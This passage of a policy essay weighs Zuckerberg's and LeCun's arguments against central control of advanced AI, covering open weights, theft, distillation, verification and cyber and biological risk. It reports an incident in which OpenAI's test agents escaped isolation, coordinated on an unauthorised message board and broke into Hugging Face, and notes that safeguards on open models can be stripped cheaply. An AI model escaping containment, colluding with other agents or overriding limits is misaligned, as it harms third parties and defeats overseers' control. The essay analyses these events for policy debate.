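His position changed little over the next two years. In 2024 he still ranked language models below a house cat, according to TechSpot. In early 2025 he told AFP that scaling them up would not produce human-level AI, Fortune (2025) reported. In the spring of 2026, after leaving Meta, he called the industry's bet that it would "complete BS" in a lecture at Brown University (2026).

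That June, however, he made an exception for coding and mathematics. In a UN keynote transcribed by Belshaw (2026) in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that language models were smart in these fields and could "invent new things a little bit" there. He explained that reasoning in both fields is closely tied to language, and that a computer can check whether a program or a theorem is correct. He thought AI could hardly improve itself outside these fields.

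"A little bit" was out of date by November. A mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and a computer verified it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other AI-assisted results from the same ten days, including proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. People still chose the questions and supplied the initial strategies, but the results show that these systems do more than repeat their training data.

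Imperatrice (2026) reported in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* that LeCun responded by joking that an AI that still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. He has a point about the physical world. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but no car can drive itself everywhere. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reported that in July he had called language models "completely useless" for data such as industrial video. His explanation for the exception is also plausible. A biologist has to test an idea in a laboratory, which takes far longer than checking a proof, so the Riemann result does not show that AI can design a pathogen.

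But the exception is large, because software runs banks, power grids and AI development itself. A system that excels only at code could still help people attack computers or build stronger AI, even if it lacks the abilities of a cat. Oversight is concerned with the harm a system can do, and even something that cannot learn, such as a nuclear warhead, can do great harm. The capability premise was a reasonable description of Llama 2, but it has failed as a general reason to put off rules. LeCun himself expected it to stop being true, since he told the Financial Times that machines would one day surpass people in most domains.

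Meta's current leaders do not share LeCun's view of language models. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) traced his public quarrel with the company in January to a disagreement about whether these models could lead to superintelligence. After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was arriving and that the coming year would be decisive. He also warned that people should not accept "a handover of society to AI", according to Euronews' *Claude cracks famous maths problem, prompting safety warning from Meta* (2026). Wang's statements make it hard for Meta to keep arguing that the technology is too weak to regulate.

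## The argument that open weights make central control futile

In an open letter on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg argued that restrictions on AI models would fail. Bills in California and Washington would have limited which models a company could publish, and some critics feared that open models would hand advanced AI to China. Zuckerberg replied that closing models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies," TIME reported. He wrote that China was good at espionage and that most technology companies were far from secure enough to stop it from stealing their weights. If all models were closed, he expected a few big companies and America's adversaries to have the best AI, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out.

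The letter concerned American policy, but the same reasoning counts against international limits. It comes down to four claims, the last of which should follow from the others:

1. Nobody can recall weights after a developer publishes them.
2. Spies will steal the weights that developers keep to themselves.
3. Foreign developers will publish comparable models anyway.
4. Controls therefore bind only those who comply.

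Zuckerberg made the claim about theft in the letter. He made the claim about foreign developers more clearly in his August 2026 essay, where he wrote that competitors copy and absorb innovations within months. Supporters of oversight generally agree that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, but they see this as a reason for stricter control.

### Why nobody can recall a model

The 810-gigabyte file for the largest version of Llama 3.1 stores each of its 405 billion weights in 16 bits, or two bytes. Users can shrink it by rounding the weights. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and 4 bits only 16, so a 4-bit copy is much cruder, but it is also a quarter of the size:

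405 billion × 4 ÷ 8 ≈ 203 gigabytes

That fits on a 256-gigabyte memory stick. Rounding the weights loses some accuracy, though moderate rounding may lose very little. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, an open model made by the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI ran it on its own servers at 8 bits per weight instead of 16 and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission or help, and Z.ai could not have stopped it.

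Copying also defeats the sum that nuclear inspectors use to detect theft, in which they compare the stock that should be present with the stock they find. Suppose a developer keeps one copy of a model on a server. An intruder copies it overnight, and inspectors count again in the morning:

1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 copies unaccounted for

Inspectors can detect the theft of plutonium by measuring how much is left, but this doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Inspectors could instead check records of who opened the file and how much data left the building, but a skilled intruder may alter them.

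Finding the stolen copy is also hard. Software can identify an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, warned that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

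Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) puts the cost at less than $200. The House committee put it at a few thousand dollars for GLM-5.3, a much stronger Z.ai model from August 2026.

Publishing a model's weights does not give outsiders everything its developer has. Nobel and colleagues pointed out that a brilliant engineer outside Meta could have adjusted Llama 2 but could not have turned it into Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data. The biggest models also need expensive servers, although that barrier does not last long. In an August 2025 finding listed in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

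An oversight scheme cannot rely on withdrawing a model after something goes wrong, because published weights cannot be recalled. It can still include a check before release, which is more important when nobody can correct a mistake later.

### How secure closed weights are

Zuckerberg's description of the industry was probably fair when he wrote it. In February 2023 Meta offered the original LLaMA only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. A 2024 RAND Corporation study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, described 38 ways to attack a developer and concluded that protection against the most capable states would take much more investment.

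Some companies have since strengthened their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, which turns the size of a model into a form of protection. With a limit of 100 megabits a second, for example, the 810-gigabyte file would take:

810 × 8,000 ÷ 100 = 64,800 seconds, or 18 hours

A thief who first rounded the weights to 4 bits would need only four and a half hours, so a useful limit has to be much lower. The security standard Anthropic adopted that month did not cover state programmes specifically targeting the company, the attackers Zuckerberg was worried about.

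Some indirect evidence suggests that theft of model weights is not yet routine. According to the House committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. A company that had the weights would have little need to do this. But a successful theft could stay secret, and an intelligence service might not share stolen weights with commercial developers.

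Publishing a model would not be harmless even if theft were certain. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admitted hostile actors could easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free." A spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, while publication also gives it to criminals and to states that couldn't have stolen it. Zuckerberg could answer that China gets the model either way, so secrecy hurts only everyone else. That argument weakens the case for closed models as a way to hold back Beijing, but it has much less force against keeping dangerous models from the general public.

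Poor security can also be an argument for oversight. The agency OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023 would have set security requirements for the most powerful systems, and Zuckerberg's letter suggests companies were not achieving adequate security on their own.

### How far behind open models are

*Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers that had released formidable open-weight models. How much these releases undermine central control depends on how soon the models match the best closed ones.

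Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. Epoch AI and CAISI both test general ability, Epoch with its own index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking skills, as have Epoch's researchers, whose work Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

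| Source | Date | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

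The choice of test explains some of the variation, because developers can train a model towards public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. The model scored 98.6 percent on a public set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 41.7 percent against 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The gap in mathematics was small partly because the problems were too easy to separate the two models.

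Even two indexes from the same firm can give different results. Artificial Analysis, whose long-run index Raschka used, also runs a test of current models. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5.1 on that test and that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. All these comparisons use released models, but Raschka noted that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the real lag could be longer.

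It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Epoch put the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. But AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from a range of 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

An average can also hide a large gap in the most dangerous skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the worst outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

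That gap soon shrank. In August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic staff Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own. They compared it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to selected users. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open ones, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model so far.

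Zuckerberg has therefore been right that comparable models would appear abroad, usually two to eight months later. Whether this continues depends on decisions that could change. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. The House committee said Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

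### Distillation as a route around controls

Distillation lets a developer learn from a closed model without obtaining its weights. The developer sends many questions to the stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can save a great deal of work.

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory on it. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

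Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is closer to the Chinese position on this. In his August 2026 essay, he objected to framing distillation as harmful and defended "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe." He also opposed restricting access to foreign open models, and argued that the United States could not lead in open models if it restricted its own developers' use of distillation.

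If distillation matters as much as Zuckerberg and Washington seem to think, foreign developers depend more on American labs than proponents of the futility argument assume. The owner of a closed model can block suspicious accounts, and a slowdown among the leading labs would also slow the developers who learn from them. Neither measure would stop distillation completely, but publishing the weights removes any chance of blocking it, because people can then query their own copies in private. If distillation matters little, Chinese developers could probably keep going without American models, which would strengthen Zuckerberg's claim about foreign competition.

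### Controls before release

Once a model is published, a rule against possessing it is close to unenforceable. But a government can act much earlier, when a developer is buying chips or starting a large training run, and Ansari found that some of the tools for this are usable now or will be soon.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Baker and four colleagues, was also cautiously optimistic that states could eventually check one another's compliance. It described six largely independent ways to do this, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Using several at once would make cheating harder, because a state that got around the chips' security features would still have to stop its engineers from reporting it. But many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been seriously tested.

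The bigger difficulty is that good models keep getting cheaper to train. A treaty might cover every training run above a certain number of calculations, much as EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Epoch AI's estimates show what can go wrong:

| Model | Released | Training calculations | Epoch capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
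| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computing. A limit of 10²⁵ operations would have covered GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which is much more capable. Epoch calls the Grok 4 computing estimate speculative, so the ratio is uncertain, but the problem would remain even if the estimate were far off. Each time governments lowered the limit to keep up, they would have to regulate more companies, and violations would be harder to spot.

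Developers can also spread training over many sites, so that no single building attracts attention. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² calculations, while Llama 3.1's largest version took 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than 600 times as many. Distributed training at that scale did not threaten a treaty on frontier models, but it would if developers could train frontier models the same way.

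The largest training runs tend to produce new capabilities first, so an agreement covering them could give governments advance notice of a dangerous capability and some control over its first release. The agreement could not contain the capability indefinitely, because other developers would later reproduce it with less computing power.

The claim that controls bind only those who comply is strongest against licensing in the United States alone, because an American licensing rule would not stop Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing their weights. It is weaker against an agreement that includes China, since the two countries are home to most of the leading developers. China might refuse to join or might cheat, but those are problems of diplomacy and verification, and the ease of copying files does not show that they can't be solved.

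### Export controls and Meta's own releases

Zuckerberg's support for export controls on chips is hard to reconcile with the idea that control is futile. He called the controls "successful" at slowing foreign labs, even though Chinese developers never agreed to them. By his own account, then, governments can slow developers who do not cooperate.

His view that physical goods are easier to control than knowledge might reconcile the two positions, but limits on large training runs would also rely on controlling chips. An international limit would hold back Meta as well as its foreign rivals. That may be a good reason for an American company to prefer export controls, but it has no bearing on whether a limit would work.

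He also objected to delaying American releases by even a month, and called a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable". If a month or two matters that much in commerce and geopolitics, it is hard to argue that the same delay is worthless when it keeps a dangerous capability from attackers.

Meta also helped create the spread it now describes as unavoidable. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of eight key open models from 2023 and 2024, four of them Meta's. By Raschka's measure, the largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out. Chinese developers also learned from these releases. The start-up 01.AI, for instance, used Llama's architecture for its Yi models in 2023.

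But open models have continued to spread without Meta. Of the ten models from 2025 and 2026 in Lambert's timeline, nine are Chinese and one is OpenAI's. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, then kept its next major language model, Muse Spark, closed. In August 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta would soon resume publishing some open models. The pause is a rough test of Meta's importance, and Chinese developers kept publishing stronger models throughout it. If Meta had held back in 2023, open models might have developed more slowly, but by 2026 a decision by Meta alone would probably have made little difference.

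### Preventing spread and delaying it

For some risks, delaying the spread of a technology is enough, but much of the futility argument assumes that a control has failed if the technology eventually spreads. Fasano and colleagues reported that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview during its limited release to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders had about five months before a comparable open model arrived. How much this helped depended on how quickly companies repaired their software and users installed the updates.

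That time matters more after a capability spreads. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A closed model with the same skill would also be dangerous, but its developer could refuse such requests and close accounts.

A delay of a few months would help much less against a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer. The futility argument is most persuasive here, since a control that only delays may not be enough. But if a capability is too dangerous ever to spread, and every capability eventually spreads, it is safer to stop the first developer from building it than to let companies publish it. Bengio's demand that nobody build a system capable of large-scale harm follows from that reasoning,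 and Zuckerberg's premises support it at least as well as they support open release.

Zuckerberg himself sees some value in delay. In his essay, he allows for giving the US government time to secure critical systems when new capabilities emerge, and "potentially some period of advantage in using advanced systems."

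## The argument that central control would be harmful

Zuckerberg thinks central control of advanced AI would be dangerous even if governments could achieve it. He made the case in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), and at greater length two weeks later in his essay for Meta. It has four steps:

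1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence can be benevolent to everyone.
2. Restricting access leaves superintelligence under the control of a few people, companies or governments, or of the AI itself.
3. People who have their own AI agents compete, and so keep one another in check.
4. Giving superintelligence to everyone is therefore safer than restricting it.

Zuckerberg argued that "humanity is not a monoculture" and that a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He would rather align each agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He complained that one leading model had refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

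Zuckerberg is right that no AI can please everyone about school tests. But people disagree much less about the disasters that supporters of oversight want to prevent, and hardly anyone wants an engineered pandemic. The first step of his argument is also about a world with only one AI, which the nuclear-style proposals do not call for. OpenAI's founders wanted one agency to oversee many developers. For his argument to apply to that agency, Zuckerberg has to show that oversight would leave only a few people in control.

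### The lawyer and the hacker

Zuckerberg defends the third step with two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he expects justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side can often afford much better representation. In the second, a sole owner of a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair flaws, and all systems would become more secure.

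Both examples compare a single owner with universal ownership. They leave out the arrangements in between, such as ownership by a few dozen supervised developers or early access for the people who defend hospitals and power grids.

The courtroom example is a good argument for having many AIs, but it is also an unusually favourable case because it depends on a strong central authority. Two lawyers argue before a judge, under rules neither of them wrote, and the state enforces the result. Without the judge, two equally brilliant lawyers might only prolong the dispute.

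Computer security has no such referee, and whether defenders gain as much as attackers depends largely on who acts first. Suppose a bank runs a model over its software and repairs every flaw the model can find. A thief who later runs the same model, with similar computing power, will probably find little. If the thief runs it first, or the bank takes a month to install the repairs, the thief has the advantage. Epoch AI's Firefox tests showed the risk of such a delay, as GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into attacks before users had the update.

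Zuckerberg expects defenders to win for good once superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. That is plausible for new software, but hospitals and factories often keep old systems running for decades.

### LeCun on culture and the printing press

LeCun's argument is about who supplies people's information. He presented it at UN headquarters in New York on 23 June 2026, according to Richardson's *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. He had left Meta six months earlier and spoke for himself, though he said he had given the Security Council a very similar message 18 months before, while still at the company.

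According to the United Nations transcript, LeCun expects nearly everything people read and ask to go through AI assistants. Every AI system is biased, he said, so it would be dangerous for democracy, local cultures and smaller languages if all the assistants came from a handful of companies on the US West Coast and in China. He wants people to have a wide choice of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. Most countries cannot build a leading model alone, so he proposed an open one that anyone could adapt.

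LeCun's plan for building it is Project Tapestry. Participants would train a shared model on their own computers and exchange only its weights, so that a national library, for example, could contribute without handing over its archive. LeCun said he had tried without success to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important role in such a plan.

The danger LeCun describes already exists without an international agency. An agency could make it worse by banning open weights altogether. But an assistant can know Estonian politics without being exceptionally good at hacking, so LeCun could accept a limit on only the most dangerous models and keep most of his cultural argument. Open weights also do not guarantee variety. In July he complained that the credible providers of open platforms were "all Chinese," French Tech Journal reported. Developers can retrain those models for local use, but the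 retrained models probably keep some of the original companies' choices.

In the UN speech, LeCun also likened restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the 15th century out of fear of what people would print. He called this "medieval obscurantism". Pope Innocent VIII did order printers in 1487 to submit books for church approval, and England required licences for most of the period until 1695. After that, English printers could publish without permission, though courts could still punish them for libel.

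The comparison works well for AI as a source of information but less well for AI agents, because a book does harm only through a reader who acts on it, whereas an agent can break into a computer network itself. LeCun told the UN audience that the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapons were widely overstated. Less than three weeks later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers.

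### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a computer scientist and co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made an earlier and more detailed argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). It responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models.

Howard began by observing that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, is harmless. He argued that the only way to be sure people do not misuse a model is to keep it from them and offer a restricted service instead. The developer's staff would still have the full model, and could use it to build the next one faster than anyone outside. Rivals would then have a strong incentive to train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million, or to get the weights through bribery, blackmail or theft. He warned that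 a licensing board with the final say over who could build such models might become the most powerful group in the world.

Much of this argument depends on regulators demanding a guarantee of safety. Regulators of medicines and aircraft accept some risk, and an AI regulator could do the same, which would allow more public releases. But Howard is right that a strict standard would restrict open models most, because no test can cover everything people might do with the weights.

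Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI but not its development. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because models cannot cause harm without being used. But the models that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them internally, and the main one was not intended for release. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then a regulator of use would have to inspect AI laboratories.

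Howard also wrote, "We have time," and cited an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043. Zuckerberg now expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years. If he is right, governments have much less time to learn from experience than Howard assumed.

Howard's concern that central control would be hard to undo has held up better. *All Watched Over* (2026), a Windows on Theory blog post written after a conversation with Altman, makes a similar point. It credits America's survival to checks and balances rather than saintly presidents, and expresses doubt that centralised means will lead to a decentralised future. Supporters of oversight can answer that publishing weights is also irreversible. Governments have at least repealed licensing laws before, as England did with printing, but a government that controlled superintelligence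 might be much harder to remove.

### Unequal computing power

Giving everyone the same model does not give them equal power, because some people can run it far more than others. Meta plans to offer billions of people a free version and to sell extra computing power through an auction. Zuckerberg says the auction will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction directs capacity to those willing and able to pay the most, so a rich company's priorities will count for more than a poor person's.

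A test by UK AISI and CAISI gives an idea of what extra computing can buy. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 attacked a simulated corporate network, a job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts. If 10 percent were its true success rate, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

10 attempts: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

50 attempts: 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5 percent

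The rate is uncertain because there were only ten attempts. The simulated network also had no active defenders, who would probably notice someone making 50 break-in attempts. Even so, the same weights are more dangerous in the hands of someone who can pay for more attempts, and the price is not very high. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one run of this size cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a weaker open model, so 50 attempts would cost about $2,300.

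The largest open models are harder to use than these prices suggest. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. This helps security but weakens the claim that open weights empower everyone. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, made the same point in introducing LeCun: "Access is not the same as capability."

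When Zuckerberg discusses misuse, he relies on an expectation that police, armies and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes better models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, pointed out that this conflicts with Zuckerberg's demand that everyone have the same models. The conflict is only partial, because people could share a model while defenders ran it more. But some defenders, such as small hospitals, may have less to spend on computing power than the gangs attacking them.

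Wide access can also leave the supplier in control. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a longtime supporter of decentralised AI, argued that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with AI assistance, reported that Goertzel was worried about personal agents all running on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences. On the day Zuckerberg published his essay, Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). People who run Muse Glimmer on their own computers do not depend on Meta's permission, but Meta can withdraw access to a model that runs on its servers.

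Zuckerberg identified an even greater threat to the balance. An AI that improves itself might find ways to get 100 times more intelligence from the same electricity. A lab with just over 1 percent of the world's computing power would then outweigh everyone else:

1 × 100 = 100, against 99 for the rest of the world

Zuckerberg's solution is for several labs to reach this stage at about the same time, while committing most of their computing power to people's own goals. Each lab would need to know that the others were keeping to the plan, because a secret lead of a few weeks could decide the outcome. He did not explain how they would check. Inspectors with access to data centres could do it, so this part of his argument seems to require the international verification he leaves out.

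### Agents that cooperated

The attack on Hugging Face is also a test of whether AI agents will keep one another in check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the company was measuring several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Agents stuck on difficult tasks escaped from their isolated computers and searched other companies' systems for the answers.

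OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Instead they set up an unauthorised message board, shared discoveries and divided the work. Some agents' written reasoning included doubts about whether the attack was allowed, but the intrusion continued. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked why a balance of power would help if superintelligences "swarm together contrary to human preferences".

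The agents came from one company, and most were copies of the same model. Zuckerberg wants agents to have different owners, and he thinks the balance would be stronger if rival labs gave their models different values. Agents with different owners and values might have more reason to oppose one another. But if billions of people used Meta's agents, many of those would also be copies of one model. The incident shows that having many agents is not enough to create a balance, though it does not prove that a balance is impossible.

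Competition could also weaken human control even if every agent obeys its owner. Mowshowitz argued that if everyone has equally capable AI, people who hand over their decisions will outcompete those who do not. A trader who approves every purchase, for example, will be slower than one who lets an agent trade alone, and will have to give up control or lose money. Zuckerberg's theory depends on people continuing to direct their agents, but he did not address this pressure.

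### Rare misuse among many users

Even if nearly everyone uses AI responsibly, the number of users affects the risk. Suppose a million people have access to a powerful model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to attempt a catastrophe. The chance of at least one attempt is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

Now suppose defences stop 99 percent of attempts. Each user's chance of succeeding falls to one in 100 million, and the chance of at least one success becomes:

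1 − (1 − 0.00000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 percent

So good defences can make wide access much safer, as Zuckerberg claims. But he wants to reach billions of people. With a billion users and the same odds, there would be about 1,000 attempts, and defences that stopped 99 percent of them would still let about 10 through. To bring the chance of any success back to 1 percent, the defences would have to stop 99.999 percent of attempts.

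These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Attempts are also not independent, since one person's successful method can spread to others. The calculation illustrates that the case for wide access depends on how well defences work and how bad a single failure would be. Cybersecurity and biology differ greatly in both respects.

### Cybersecurity

Hugging Face's response to the attack is probably the best recent example of an open model helping a defender. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading closed models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the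 usual days.

Zuckerberg cited the incident as a case of a company using open models to "patch vulnerabilities", but Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work out what the attackers had done. It also said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a broader lesson, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere," in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hosting open models is a large part of his company's business.

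A closed model could have done the same work if its developer had approved Hugging Face as a trusted user. Mowshowitz claimed that Hugging Face had refused on principle to join OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for such users. Small organisations may struggle to get approval during an attack, so open models would still be useful to them.

The same openness helps attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A model that doesn't refuse such tasks is useful both to investigators analyzing attack code and to the attackers who write it.

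The attack came from closed models, so keeping a model inside a laboratory does not make it safe. This partly supports Zuckerberg's warning that the greatest danger is labs keeping powerful models for themselves. But publishing OpenAI's model would not have prevented the attack, and would have given anyone the same abilities. Better isolation and outside inspection of OpenAI's tests might have prevented it. Chan and Ortutay reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, cited at least three incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies.

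*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by February 2026, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. Open models have become much better at hacking since then. Most cyberattacks still do damage that people can repair, and defenders can learn from one attack before the next, so wide access to last year's hacking ability is defensible. For the newest abilities, it makes more sense to give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

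### Biology

Zuckerberg is less certain about biological weapons. He wrote that there are "few historical precedents" to show how likely the danger is, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely caused serious trouble. He suggested that biological attacks may be less profitable than cyberattacks. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

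The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which was not after money, tried and failed to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The cult had funds and trained scientists, so its failures with biological weapons suggest that practical know-how was a major obstacle, which AI could weaken.

One sign that this is possible is how well open models do on a test of biological troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical skill scientists usually learn in a laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model in August 2025. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate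 for human experts. Doing well on a test is still much easier than making a weapon, which also takes equipment, materials and practice.

The results help explain why developers keep publishing such models. If similar models are already available, another release adds little risk. But every developer can use this reasoning, so each release helps justify the next. The safeguards on later models have not solved the problem. SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

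Defence is also slower in biology than in computing. Giving everyone an AI biologist does not make their bodies resistant to a new virus. Britain became the first Western country to authorise a COVID-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and by then more than a million people had died worldwide. Zuckerberg wants faster approval of treatments and tighter control of dangerous materials. Both would help, and Howard thought it easier to secure laboratory equipment than all the world's computers. But neither measure is in place on the scale Zuckerberg's argument requires.

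Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of," such as an engineered pandemic. This is the most serious gap in the argument. Waiting for examples of harm is reasonable when the first is likely to be small, but in biology the first could kill millions. The lack of precedents is a reason for caution before publishing a model's weights, since nobody could withdraw them afterwards.

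### Oversight without monopoly

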